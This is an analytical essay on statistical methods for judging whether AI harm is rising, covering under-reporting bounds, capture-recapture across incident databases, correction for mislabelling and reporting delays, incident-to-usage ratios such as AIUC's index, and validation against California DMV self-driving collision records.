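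Kumar and colleagues calculated bounds for disputed labels. In their registry, an AI agent itself acted in 380 records, of which 124 (33%) involved actual harm. For 113 records in the whole registry, it was debatable who or what had acted. Assigning each of these in whichever way lowers the share gives 27%, and doing the opposite gives 42%. This range is fairly narrow, but it covers only doubts about the records in the registry. If the registry contained half of all such events (again illustrative), the bounds for the 33% would be 16% and 66%.

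The bounds on a trend depend on what the analyst assumes about p in each year. The table applies different illustrative assumptions to the AIID's counts.

| Assumption about p in 2024 and 2025 | Harm events in 2025 divided by harm events in 2024 |
|---|---|
| It did not change | 1.55 |
| It rose or fell by a factor of at most 1.25 | 1.24 to 1.94 |
| It was between 5% and 20% in both years | 0.39 to 6.2 |
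| It was between 1% and 100% in both years | 0.016 to 155 |

The interval in the third row is too wide to be useful. Its lower bound requires p to have quadrupled in a single year, and its upper bound requires p to have fallen by three quarters. Few people would believe either change, but the assumption allows both. Limiting how fast p can change narrows the interval much more than knowing roughly how large p is, so it makes sense to focus on the change. Brown and colleagues warn that bounds are less informative than a corrected estimate and can be difficult to interpret. Bounds are most useful when a conclusion holds across the whole interval, because nobody then has to agree on the exact values. The conclusion that harm rose in 2025 holds across the interval in the second row but not in the third.

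### Estimating unrecorded events from two databases

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two databases to estimate how many events neither recorded. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking one catch and seeing how many marked animals turn up in the next. Epidemiologists use it to correct disease rates for cases missing from their records.

Suppose one database has 300 entries for a year, a second has 400, and 60 events are in both (these and the other capture-recapture figures are illustrative). The first database contains 60 of the second's 400 events, or 15%. If events in the second database were just as likely as other events to enter the first, the first contains 15% of all events, and the total is 300/0.15 = 2,000.

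| | In the second database | Not in the second database |
|---|---|---|
| In the first database | 60 | 240 |
| Not in the first database | 340 | Unknown |

The whole estimate depends on that condition. To relax it, let θ be the factor by which appearing in one database multiplies the odds of appearing in the other. The unknown cell is then θ × 240 × 340 / 60, or 1,360 × θ. Adding the 640 events that at least one database recorded gives

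total = 640 + 1,360 × θ.

If the databases are independent, θ is 1 and the total is 2,000. If appearing in one triples the odds of appearing in the other, the total is 4,720. If it halves the odds, the total is 1,320. All three totals fit the counts of 300, 400 and 60, so θ cannot be estimated from the two databases and becomes another sensitivity parameter.

For AI incidents, θ is probably well above 1. Mengesha and colleagues think it likely that the AIID and the OECD's monitor share many of their news sources, so an article in a major outlet can put an event into both. Some databases also supply incidents to others. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists AIAAIC among the main submitters to the AIID, with 25 of the 657 incidents it held in May 2024. Any estimate from the overlap between the AIID and AIAAIC would count those 25 as independent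 discoveries.

Two databases can be dependent even if they never share a source, because some events are more newsworthy than others. Suppose there are 400 prominent events and 4,000 obscure ones, and each database independently records half of the prominent events and 5% of the obscure ones. Each database will have 400 entries, and about 110 events will be in both. The standard calculation gives a total of 1,455, but the true total is 4,400. Almost all the shared events are prominent, which makes both databases look far more complete than they are.

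These problems all bias the total downwards, so the estimate under independence is best read as a low one, but there are exceptions. Atherton's search of local coverage in Kosovo, for example, probably added events that other databases lacked, which lowers θ. Missing a match between two entries for the same event also pushes the total up. If an analyst found only 45 of the 60 matches, the estimate would rise from 2,000 to 2,667. Matches are easy to miss when one database splits a story into several entries and another groups a series of harms into one.

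Capture-recapture needs to know which incidents appear in more than one database, and published merged datasets don't always include this overlap. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. They removed duplicates and credited each incident to one source, so these counts don't show the overlap. With overlap data from all three databases, an analyst could also estimate how strongly the databases in each pair depend on each other, but would still have to assume that this dependence is the same for events inside and outside the third database.

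Searching more databases doesn't help count events that could not have entered any of them. For example, a bank's internal record of a faulty credit model cannot reach the press if nobody outside the bank sees it. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source but decline to estimate what they missed, because the sources overlap and are not a random sample.

Capture-recapture may still be useful for trends. Suppose that in the following year the two databases have 450 and 600 entries, each up 50%, with 135 in common. Under independence, the total is again 2,000, so the whole rise in recorded incidents is due to better reporting. If θ is 3 in both years, the totals are 4,720 and 4,170, a fall of 12%. The totals under the two assumptions differ by a factor of more than two, but harm did not rise under either. For trends, as with p, whether θ changed matters more than how large it was.

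### Correcting for wrong labels

Besides missing some incidents, databases put others in the wrong category and include events that are not incidents. Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a person or program sorts events. Sensitivity is the probability of giving a label to an event that should have it, and specificity is the probability of leaving it off an event that should not.

Suppose a classifier marks some AI incidents as "fraud". The share it marks consists of true frauds that it caught and other incidents that it marked by mistake:

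labelled share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (labelled share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Pearl uses the same algebra for an imperfect measure of a common cause. Suppose sensitivity is 0.85, specificity is 0.95, and the share of incidents labelled as fraud rises from 10% to 15%. The true share then rises from 0.05/0.80 = 6.25% to 0.10/0.80 = 12.5%. The true share doubles, but the labelled share grows by only half because false positives add almost the same number of percentage points in both years and so dilute the growth.

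That calculation assumes that the classifier was equally good in both years. If its specificity fell from 95% to just under 90%, the labelled share would rise from 10% to 15% with no change in fraud's true share. No change in sensitivity could have the same effect, because only 6.25% of the incidents were frauds and catching every one would raise the labelled share only to about 11%. For an uncommon category, then, an analyst should worry first about specificity.

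The events that the OECD's monitor looks for are much rarer than this. Of about 1,000 AI-related news events a day, by the lower of the OECD's two figures, around 10 enter the monitor. If the whole procedure had a specificity of 99.5% (an illustrative value), about five of those ten would be false positives. At 99%, all ten could be. The OECD's successive filters should keep specificity high, but each one can discard real incidents and so lower sensitivity. Replacing one of the language models could easily change the count more than a year's growth in harm does.

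Brown and colleagues advise using sensitivity and specificity rather than checking a sample of entries and applying the percentage found correct to every year, because that percentage depends on how common the true category is. In the fraud example, 53% of the labels are correct in the first year and 71% in the second, although the classifier has not changed.

Many researchers now use language models to label incidents, and they usually report how well the labels agree. Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label every incident and compared its labels with a human coder's on 100 of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.92. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, agreed with the first almost as well on the type of risk (0.88 to 0.90) but less well on who had deployed the system (0.66 to 0.84). This is a careful check by the standards of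 the field, but kappa cannot be used in the correction formula because it combines both kinds of error into one number. Two models from the same developer may also make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement exaggerates their accuracy.

Human labels are an imperfect standard too. Two members of the team behind the dataset on children independently labelled 150 incidents. Their agreement, on a similar scale, was 0.73 for the category of harm, 0.67 for what had gone wrong, and 0.58 for whether to flag a case as a plausible worst case. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat their findings about the causes of failure as provisional. A language model would also have difficulty with the distinctions they found hardest, such as the one between improper and malicious use.

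Published trends for kinds of AI harm already depend on such labels. Booth describes a tool from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that uses a language model to sort AIID entries by harm and severity. According to its labels, reports of malicious use have risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. The tool had not been fully validated. A fake video of a politician could reasonably go into either category, so part of the fall in misinformation may be due to similar incidents being labelled as malicious use.

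### Several imperfect labels and no correct ones

The correction formula needs a sensitivity and a specificity, which are usually estimated by comparing the labels with correct ones for a sample of cases. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, propose a method that uses three or more imperfect labels for each item and needs no correct ones. They also warn that labels with an accuracy above 90% can still badly bias a later analysis, because the errors tend to be related to other variables in it. Taking a majority vote of the labels reduces the errors, but it still isn't safe to ignore those that remain.

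Three labels can be enough because they provide as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. Three models that each answer yes or no can produce eight patterns of answers, such as yes-yes-no. The shares of these patterns add to 100%, so only seven are independent. The seven unknowns are the true share of yes cases and each model's sensitivity and specificity. Two models would provide only three independent numbers for five unknowns. The solution also requires the models to do better than guessing, because the patterns alone can't distinguish a good labeller from one that always gets the answer backwards.

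The counting works only if the models' errors are independent. In the classical version of the method, this means that among texts with the same true label, one model's mistake does not make another's more likely. This is implausible for language models, which tend to mislabel the same difficult texts. Egami and Shin therefore assume independence only among texts with the same measured features, such as length, difficulty and a numerical representation of the content. They suggest using models from different families and varying the prompts to make the assumption more plausible. With more than three labels, an analyst can also partly test it, because there are more patterns than unknowns. Egami and Shin also cite an alternative that allows any dependence between errors, but it requires outside information about the labels' accuracy and yields bounds instead of a single estimate.

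For incident data, the assumption is likely to fail when the reports themselves are wrong, so the method can correct only mistakes in reading the reports. If a newspaper wrongly blames an AI system for an ordinary software fault, every model that reads the article will probably label the fault an AI incident. The article may look no different from an accurate one, so adjusting for its features won't help. In the extreme case, three models that always made the same mistakes would always agree, and the calculation would estimate that they make no errors.

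### Late reports and changing search effort

An incident can also be missing from a count because it is not yet public. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed incidents from April, and in September Google confirmed one from May. A count of April to June incidents made on 30 June would have missed all of these, while a later count could include them. Recent periods therefore tend to look safer than they were, and comparing a recent period with one from several years ago understates growth in incidents.

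Such delays are normal. Allmendinger and colleagues found that databases list incidents under a date a median of 117 days after the harm began, among incidents with both dates. A quarter of the gaps were 5 days or less, and another quarter were 485 days or more. If harms began evenly through the year and the gaps were spread evenly between those values, about half of all incidents would be listed under a later year than the one in which the harm began. Part of the gap is not delay, because the dataset treats a long-running episode as one incident and dates it from its start.

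A stable reporting delay has little effect on a long-run growth rate, because it shifts the whole series by the same amount. But it blurs sudden changes, which makes it harder to link a jump in incidents to the release of a particular model. If the delay shortens, more than a year's worth of incidents can be reported in one year and look like a surge.

The choice of date can also affect conclusions about what came first. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had warned investors about a type of risk before an incident of that type occurred. When they used only the databases' dates, another 106 incidents appeared to have come after a warning, because those dates were later and gave companies more time to issue one. The main result changed little. Companies had disclosed the type of risk neither before nor after the incident in 50% of cases with the original dates and 47% with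 the later ones.

Analysts can count only incidents that became public within a fixed time of occurring, and apply the same limit to every period. This treats old and new periods equally, but a limit of 60 days would exclude the Anthropic and Google incidents. Analysts can also divide a recent count by the share of incidents that usually become public within the time that has passed. If, hypothetically, 60% of incidents are normally public after six months, a count of 90 at that point gives an estimated total of 150. This correction assumes that future delays will resemble past ones. Its total will be too low if the past delays come from a database that is still missing the slowest reports.

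It may also give the wrong answer if companies change how hard they look for incidents. Outsiders can rarely detect an incident that happens during a developer's internal tests, so whether it reaches a database depends almost entirely on the developer. Developers and other companies have supplied few of the recorded incidents so far. Among 1,901 incidents that involved companies registered with the US securities regulator, Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies had reported fewer than 2%. If developers started to search old logs and publish what they found, many incidents would appear for periods that had seemed quiet. The higher counts would correct the record for those periods, but they would not show that systems had since become more dangerous.

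A few people do much of the searching for incidents outside the companies. Seven submitters accounted for more than 70% of the AIID's incidents in May 2024, according to Agarwal and Nene, although one of the seven is a combined entry for everyone who submitted anonymously. Atherton accounted for 23%. If he had submitted twice as many and everyone else the same number, the database would have been 23% larger with no additional harm events. A few active submitters can therefore increase p by a sizeable part of the 55% that would explain the rise in 2025.

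Kumar and colleagues measured how much a result can depend on individual sources. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted as an agent, 24% involved actual harm. Removing all records from the largest source, a single website, raised the share to 31%, and removing the ten largest sources raised it to 40%. Much of this increase comes from differences between kinds of source. Of the 285 records in the registry that came from researchers' demonstrations or responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities, only 5 involved actual harm, compared with 179 of the 202 that came from real attacks and spontaneous failures. A year with more demonstrations and disclosures would therefore have a lower apparent share of harmful incidents, so Kumar and colleagues do not interpret their yearly figures as a trend in risk.

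An analyst can limit this problem by counting only incidents from sources that were active throughout the period. This removes the effect of new sources, but not the effect of more thorough reporting by existing ones, and it may exclude the sources that cover new kinds of harm.

### Shares of coverage

The OECD avoids some of these difficulties in its February 2026 study of media-reported trends by using shares instead of counts. It classifies the share of coverage for each of 14 themes, such as child safety, privacy and health, as increasing, intermittent or declining.

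The benefit is easy to see with two themes, A and B. Their recorded incidents are in the ratio

R_A / R_B = (H_A / H_B) × (p_A / p_B).

If press interest in AI as a whole doubles, p_A and p_B both double, and the ratio stays the same. Growth in AI news, a larger team of editors and better software for collecting articles also cancel out, as long as they affect every theme equally. The OECD can therefore compare themes without knowing p for any of them.

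Changes in reporting or labeling that affect one theme more than another don't cancel out of the themes' shares. Suppose that privacy violations and deepfakes each cause 100 harm events a year and that the press initially covers 10% of both. If editors then lose interest in privacy, and coverage falls to 5% for privacy violations and rises to 20% for deepfakes, the share of deepfakes among reported events rises from 50% to 80% with no change in either harm. Public attention constantly moves between topics, so this kind of change is more likely than one that affects all themes alike. Labeling incidents with a newer language model can cause a similar shift if it classifies borderline cases between two themes differently.

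Shares also leave out the total number of incidents. If privacy violations grew from 100 to 150 while deepfakes grew from 100 to 300, and reporting did not change, the privacy share would fall from 50% to 33%. A reader might conclude that privacy violations had become less common, when they had grown by half. Because shares must add to 100%, one fast-growing theme can lower the shares of several others.

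The OECD divides incidents by all AI news, which also removes the effect of general growth in AI coverage. In a January 2026 conference presentation, the OECD (2026) reported that this share was stable, whereas its monitor's website describes it as falling. A stable share shows only that the number of incidents in the monitor grew about as fast as other AI news. To learn whether AI became safer to use, an analyst has to divide incidents by the amount of use instead.

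## Dividing incidents by the amount of use

Road-safety agencies divide deaths by miles driven, so that growth in traffic alone doesn't look like growth in danger. This works well because governments record almost every road death and a mile is the same length every year.

AI has no equivalent of the mile. People use it to correct spelling, write software and ask for medical advice, and nobody counts all of this in one unit. An analyst therefore needs a proxy for use as well as a proxy for harm. Let m be the measured use per unit of actual use. Changes in the reporting probability, p, multiply the measured rate, and changes in m divide it:

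measured change in harm rate = true change × (p₂/p₁) / (m₂/m₁).

A constant m cancels out of a trend, just as a constant p does. For example, counting only ChatGPT's users leaves out people who use only other chatbots, but this doesn't distort the trend if the omitted share of use stays the same. If measured use grows faster than actual use, the harm rate will seem to fall more than it did.

### How measures of use err

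| Measure of use | Change that the measure misses | Effect on the measured harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Each person uses AI more | Too high |
| Messages | Each message sets off more work | Too high |
| Tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write | Models use more tokens for the same task | Too low |
| Spending | Each dollar buys more use | Too high |
| Miles, for self-driving cars | Operators move cars to easier or harder roads | Too low or too high |

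User counts are easy to find but don't measure how heavily each person uses AI. According to *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, people who used Google's Gemini app spent about 11 minutes a day in it in November 2025, roughly 120% more than in March. ChatGPT's users spent 17 minutes, up only 6%.

User counts can also err in the other direction and overstate growth in the use of the most capable systems. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* estimates that only about 5% of ChatGPT users had a paid subscription in April 2025, and that the others mostly used models well below the state of the art. The share of users on the best models has probably been declining, in which case the number of users grew faster than use of those models. User counts also depend on the period they cover. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* cites an analysis in which ChatGPT had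 about 1.3 times as many monthly users as weekly users, so a company could seem to gain about 30% more users by switching from weekly to monthly counts.

Message counts capture some changes in use per person that user counts miss. ChatGPT's weekly messages rose by more than 500% in the year to July 2025, which PPC Land's *ChatGPT's massive scale meets challengers in race for AI dominance* attributes to both new users and heavier use by existing ones. However, a request for a synonym and an instruction that starts hours of work by an AI agent each count as one message.

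Token counts reflect the length of the work, but they also depend on how models do it. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can use orders of magnitude more tokens for a small gain in performance, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. More efficient models lower token counts. Spending understates growth in use because the price of a given level of performance has been falling. It also leaves out models that companies run themselves.

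For some harms, nobody counts how much the tools are used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* estimates how widespread deepfake tools are from their stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where people star software projects to bookmark them. It gives older stars less weight. A star shows that someone was interested in a tool, but not how many videos they made with it.

### The incident-to-usage ratio

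The appendix to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* tries to construct an AI version of deaths per vehicle-mile. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which did the analysis, certifies and insures AI agents (Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*), so it has a commercial interest in agents being insurable. AIUC asked only whether incidents and use grew at similar speeds. It did not try to estimate an absolute rate, because its sources measure very different things.

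AIUC combined four series into an incident index and five into a use index, with each series set to 1 in 2023. It gave enterprise spending double weight to balance the other four use series, which mostly measure consumer use. The growth figures in the table are partly back-calculated from AIUC's published ratios and composite results.

| Index | Series | Value in 2025 (2023 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | AIID entries that involve generative or frontier AI | 2.18 |
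| Incidents | Lawsuits about generative or frontier AI | 3.03 |
| Incidents | OpenAI's disclosures: notices under the EU's Digital Services Act, its own moderation measures, and content reported to a US child-protection centre | 145.8 |
| Incidents | Anthropic's disclosures: banned accounts, and content reported to the same centre | No usable 2023 figure |
| Use | ChatGPT's weekly users | 8.45 |
| Use | Gemini's monthly users | 106 |
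| Use | Enterprise spending on access to models (double weight) | 25 |
| Use | Daily ChatGPT messages | No 2023 figure |
| Use | Tokens that providers processed | Apparently no 2023 figure |

When cleaning the data, AIUC removed four duplicate lawsuits from a George Washington University database and used keywords to select the relevant ones, which left 173 suits for the three years. It also excluded a single bulk removal of shared links that made up more than 80% of the moderation measures OpenAI took on its own initiative in 2024. Keeping it would have made later growth in incidents look much smaller, so excluding it worked against AIUC's conclusion.

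By 2025, the incident index had risen to 3.77 and the use index to 19.26, so the ratio of incidents to use had fallen about 80% from its 2023 level. AIUC attributes the drop to more reliable technology and to users learning where it works.

### What removing a series can test

AIUC then checked whether any one source was responsible for the result. When it left out one series at a time, the ratio in 2025 ranged from 11.2% (without ChatGPT's users) to 30.9% (without the AIID). It also left out every possible pair. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 variants (9 with one series missing and 36 with two).

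The exception leaves out both the AIID and the lawsuits. Only the two companies' disclosures remain, and Anthropic's cannot be compared with 2023, so OpenAI's series determines the result. The incident index rises to 145.8, and the ratio to more than seven times its 2023 level. AIUC considers this partly an artefact of missing data, which is reasonable because OpenAI's figures under the EU law begin in 2024, leaving only child-safety reports in its series for 2023.

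Missing data also weaken the evidence from the other 44 variants. The published results fit a calculation in which messages, tokens and Anthropic's disclosures have no effect on the 2025 ratio, so removing any of them does not change it. On that calculation, only 21 of the 45 variants are distinct tests. Enterprise spending also ends up with half the weight in the use index, although AIUC notes that most of the incidents occur among consumers.

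A bigger problem is how AIUC averaged the series. It describes both indices as simple arithmetic means, but the mean of 2.18, 3.03 and 145.8 is about 50, not 3.77. The published figures instead fit a harmonic mean, which gives the slowest-growing series the most influence:

3 / (1/2.18 + 1/3.03 + 1/145.8) = 3.77.

The same formula reproduces the incident index when either OpenAI's series (2.54) or the AIID (5.94) is left out, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. AIUC could have produced a harmonic mean unintentionally by setting every series to 1 in 2025, averaging them, and then rescaling the result.

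The choice of average can reverse the conclusion. With arithmetic means, the incident index would be about 50 and the use index about 41, so incidents per unit of use would have risen by about 22%. With geometric means, another common choice for growth factors, the ratio would have fallen to about 36% of its starting level. The arithmetic result depends almost entirely on OpenAI's series, and without it the ratio would fall to 6%. There are good reasons not to let one unusual series dominate an index, but AIUC's 45 variants all seem to use the same kind of average, so they cannot show how much the result depends on that choice.

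They cannot detect a shared reporting error either. Suppose harm and use both stayed the same from 2023 to 2025, but every source became half as likely to record an incident. All 45 ratios would fall to 50%, and the analysis would seem robust. To test for this kind of error, an analyst has to vary its assumed size.

### How far reporting would have to fall

The tipping point is the fall in reporting that would fully explain the fall in the ratio, and it equals 1 divided by the ratio.

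| Comparison | Final ratio | Fall in reporting that cancels the result |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC's two indices, 2023 to 2025 | 19.6% | 5.1-fold |
| The same, without ChatGPT's users | 11.2% | 8.9-fold |
| The same, without the AIID | 30.9% | 3.2-fold |
| AIID entries and enterprise spending, 2023 to 2025 | 8.7% | 11.5-fold |
| Lawsuits and enterprise spending, 2023 to 2025 | 12.1% | 8.3-fold |
| OpenAI's moderation and ChatGPT messages, 2024 to 2025 | 87.5% | 1.14-fold |

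To cancel the main result, the share of harm events that are reported would have to fall from, say, 10% to just under 2% in two years. That is a large change for a single error, but errors in reporting and measured use multiply. If the reported share halved and measured use grew 2.6 times as much as actual use, the two errors together would cancel the result.

The 11.5-fold figure compares mostly consumer incidents with business spending, which weakens what looks like the most reassuring result. Dividing AIID entries by the number of ChatGPT users instead gives a ratio of 26% and a tipping point of 3.9, which removes about two-thirds of the apparent margin for error.

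Only the comparison of OpenAI's moderation actions with ChatGPT messages takes both figures from the same provider. Moderation actions grew 5.1-fold and messages 5.8-fold, so actions per message fell by about 12%. A 12% fall in reporting would be enough to explain that decline. Taking the message count one month earlier in 2025 would also have removed it, because 5.8-fold growth in a year is about 16% a month.

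AIUC suggests that OpenAI may have become better at finding violations, which would hide a larger improvement in safety. This could be true, but the comparison doesn't show how detection changed.

### Biases that push in opposite directions

Growing media attention inflates the AIID's ratio of incidents to usage, which hides part of any improvement. Growing neglect of routine incidents has the opposite effect and makes any improvement look larger than it is. AIUC suspects that the neglect matters much more. If so, its own result overstates the fall in the AIID's incidents per use.

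It cites two works for this suspicion. In one, Mengesha and colleagues describe under-reporting as systemic and treat incident databases as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. This is evidence about how low p is, but it doesn't show whether p fell.

AIUC expects the opposite bias in company disclosures, because companies that invest more in detection find more violations, which makes the ratio too high. Such figures can also change quickly. According to TechStory, OpenAI made 947 child-safety reports about 3,252 pieces of content in the first half of 2024, and 75,027 reports about 74,559 pieces in the first half of 2025. The number of reports grew 79-fold. The number of pieces grew 23-fold, about four times as much as messages did in AIUC's comparison.

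The two counts differ so much because a report covered more than three pieces of content on average in 2024 and about one in 2025. OpenAI says it may submit several reports about the same user or item and that it counts supplemental reports. AIUC sensibly uses pieces of content, but these figures still don't distinguish better detection from an increase in abuse. Growth has since slowed. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,226 pieces for the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier.

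AIUC also argues that its result is conservative because company disclosures include harms that the companies prevented, and because several users may send notices about the same incident. Both inflate the number of incidents, but they affect the trend only if prevented harms and duplicate notices make up a changing share of the count over time.

The number of lawsuits depends on the legal market as well as on harm. If lawyers became more willing to sue AI companies, the ratio is too high. If many people harmed in 2025 had not yet sued by the end of that year, the ratio is probably too low, because recent harms make up a larger share of the total when use is growing fast. AIUC doesn't say which way this series errs overall.

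The errors in measuring use mostly make the result more conservative. User counts don't reflect increases in use per person, and spending doesn't reflect falling prices, so both probably understate how fast use grew. Token counts could overstate that growth, but they don't seem to affect AIUC's 2025 ratio.

### What remains of the result

AIUC calls its conclusion "directional but not definitive" and says three annual figures are too few to establish a statistically significant trend. It also acknowledges that the incident index mixes actual harms, attempted misuse and unproven allegations. These concessions are substantial but don't cover the averaging problem, which affects the direction of the result as well as its size.

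The strongest evidence for a fall in incidents per use comes from the individual series. AIID entries and lawsuits both grew more slowly than each of the three measures of use with a 2023 value. Even per ChatGPT user, the slowest-growing of these measures, AIID entries fell by 74% and lawsuits by 64%. To cancel these falls, reporting would have to have dropped 3.9-fold and 2.8-fold respectively. Some fall in harm per use therefore seems more likely than not, but the 80% figure is too fragile to use as an estimate of its size.

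Even a real fall in the average rate would not prove that AI systems became safer. Suppose people use AI 1,000 million times a year, with one harm event per million uses. A company then adds AI summaries to its search engine, which brings 4,000 million new uses a year with 0.05 harm events per million. Harm events rise from 1,000 to 1,200 a year, but the average rate falls by 76%, although no existing use has become safer. An analyst can avoid mistaking this change in the mix of uses for a safety improvement by calculating a separate rate for each kind of use, if incident records and usage data are detailed enough.

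The ratio also gives every incident the same weight. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that the largest losses from AI seem to be growing. Its examples range from an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025 and 2026 that could each settle for millions of dollars. An insurer's expected loss per use is the number of incidents per use multiplied by the average loss per incident. Even if AIUC's 80% fall is exactly right, the expected loss per use rose if the average loss per incident grew more than about fivefold.

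## Checking incident records against better records

The corrections for reporting and use depend on numbers the analyst has to assume, such as how much the reporting probability, p, changed between two years. Validation data, which are more accurate records of some of the same cases, can replace some of these assumptions with estimates. Comparing them with the proxy shows how often the proxy errs and in which direction.

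Suppose a city's hospitals had to log every injury that involved an AI system. The share of logged injuries that also appear in the AIID would be an estimate of p for injuries in that city. Checking the AIID's entries for the city against the hospital log would show how many entries describe real injuries. An analyst needs both checks because a database can miss most incidents and still contain few false entries.

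These estimates apply to other places only if the errors there are similar. If the city's journalists are unusually interested in AI, p will be lower elsewhere, and correcting a national count with the city's p will give a total that is too low. Correcting a national trend requires only that p changed by the same factor in the city and the country.

Few kinds of AI harm have a better record to check incident records against. Self-driving car collisions in California do, because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies that test the cars to report their collisions and the miles they drive.

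### The California comparison

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham and colleagues compare the AIID's autonomous-vehicle incidents with the DMV's collision reports, month by month from January 2019. The AIID lists 0 to 4 incidents a month, and the DMV reports 0 to 22 collisions.

They wanted to know whether someone who had only the AIID could tell how the risk was developing, so they sorted each month into one of six phases, an idea from epidemic surveillance. A month without incidents falls into "no evidenced occurrence", and the phase of any other month depends on how high its count is and whether counts have been rising. They also ran a change-point algorithm on each series to look for dates when the average level shifted.

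| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation between the monthly counts | 0.123 |
| Highest correlation after shifting one series by up to six months | 0.199, with the AIID two months behind |
| Months in the same phase | 15.3%, against 9.7% expected by chance |
| Cohen's kappa for the phases | 0.062 |
| Shared change points | 2, out of 3 in the AIID and 5 in the DMV's record |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that the AIID's counts carry almost no information about the phase in the DMV's record. Their most telling example is Cruise, one of the two companies with the most reported collisions. It suspended operations in October 2023, after one of its cars had struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the DMV's record dropped from between six and eight a month to nearly none. In the AIID, the level of incidents was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months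 before, because media coverage had surged. (The increase is well within what chance could produce, but a reader of the AIID would certainly not have noticed the drop.)

### How much disagreement to expect

The comparison treats the DMV's record as the best available approximation to the truth. But the DMV and the AIID count different things, so a disagreement between their records isn't necessarily an error in the AIID.

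| | AIID | DMV |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Anywhere | California |
| Vehicles | Self-driving cars and cars with driver assistance, such as Tesla's | Self-driving cars under testing permits |
| Events | Alleged harms and near harms of any kind | Collisions |
| Reason for an entry | Someone published an account and someone submitted it | The company had a legal duty to report |

The AIID's 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents include allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver assistance, and a case about the navigation app Waze during a wildfire. A perfect record of Californian collisions would contain neither. Conversely, the California DMV (2026) requires a report for any collision that damages property, however slightly, and most such collisions would not interest a journalist. Alam, Zhang and colleagues, in *Collision patterns and reporting blind spots*, classified 970 of the DMV reports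 and found that 27.4% were rear-end crashes involving a self-driving car that had stopped.

Differences like these would remain even if both records were complete. To separate them from error, a researcher would have to search the AIID for each collision in the DMV's record. Monthly totals give only an upper bound on p. The California DMV's list has roughly 490 collisions from December 2020 to November 2024, and the AIID has 39 autonomous-vehicle incidents for the same months. Even if all 39 were on the state's list, the AIID would have recorded only about 8% of the collisions. For fatal crashes, p could still be close to 100%.

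Chance also limits how well such small counts can agree. Suppose the AIID recorded a constant share q of the collisions, completely at random. It would then follow the true trend faithfully, but its correlation with the monthly collisions would be only about

√( qσ² / (μ + qσ²) ),

where μ is the average number of collisions a month and σ is their standard deviation. On the DMV's list, μ is about 9.5 and σ is a little under 5. With q at 8.4%, which gives 0.8 recorded incidents a month, the expected correlation is about 0.4. The observed 0.123 should therefore be compared with 0.4, not with 1. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.34 if the months are independent, so the AIID probably does worse than a constant random sample would, but not by nearly as much as the raw figure suggests.

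The kappa of 0.062 has a similar problem. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months used in the calculation, and Abraham and colleagues put no month of the DMV's record into "no evidenced occurrence", so the two records could not agree in those 46 months, whatever happened on the roads. They agreed in 13 of the other 39 months, or 33%. Chance would produce about 21% if the DMV's phases were as common in those months as in the whole period, so the agreement there is still weak but somewhat better than chance.

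The change points provide hardly any evidence either way. They all fall a multiple of five months after January 2019, which suggests that the algorithm considered only every fifth month. That would leave 16 possible dates, and three dates picked at random from those 16 would match at least two of the DMV's five dates about one time in five.

The length of the period is also unclear. Abraham and colleagues give it as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, not 85. Their appendix numbers October 2023 as month 57, so month 0 is January 2019 and an 85-month series would end in January 2026. The DMV's list could have covered collisions up to then, but the AIID series ends in February 2025. If they filled the 11 missing AIID months with zeros, they compared those zeros with some of the busier months on the DMV's list, which would have artificially lowered the correlation. Without those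 months, kappa would be about 0.07, so this possible error doesn't explain the poor agreement on phases. The abstract of the later version, for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, still gives a kappa of 0.062.

Abraham and colleagues also make a smaller mistake in the same comparison. They write that every month from January 2019 had at least one collision, but the DMV lists none for April 2020, November 2020 or December 2023.

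They also argue that a person who knows the industry can learn more from the AIID than their algorithms did. After setting aside Tesla's incidents, they used the remaining reports to date Waymo's first appearance (2016), Cruise's expansion (2022) and Cruise's exit (2023). Their argument seems right, but this isn't much of a test of it, because anyone who follows self-driving cars already knows these dates. In a better test, experts would read incident reports about an industry whose history they don't know.

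### Incidents per mile

According to DMV figures, test cars drove 23.4 million miles in California from December 2020 to November 2024, which gives a rate of 1.67 AIID incidents per million miles. The fitted rate falls by 0.023 each month, or about 1.1 over the four years. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that more driving, rather than more risk, explains the incidents.

The fall has a p-value of 0.274 (not the reporting probability p). If the true rate had been constant, chance alone would produce a slope at least this steep, up or down, 27% of the time. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 3 incidents per million miles over the four years to a rise of about 0.9. The data are therefore consistent with a large improvement, no change, or a moderate deterioration. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that the trend is not statistically significant.

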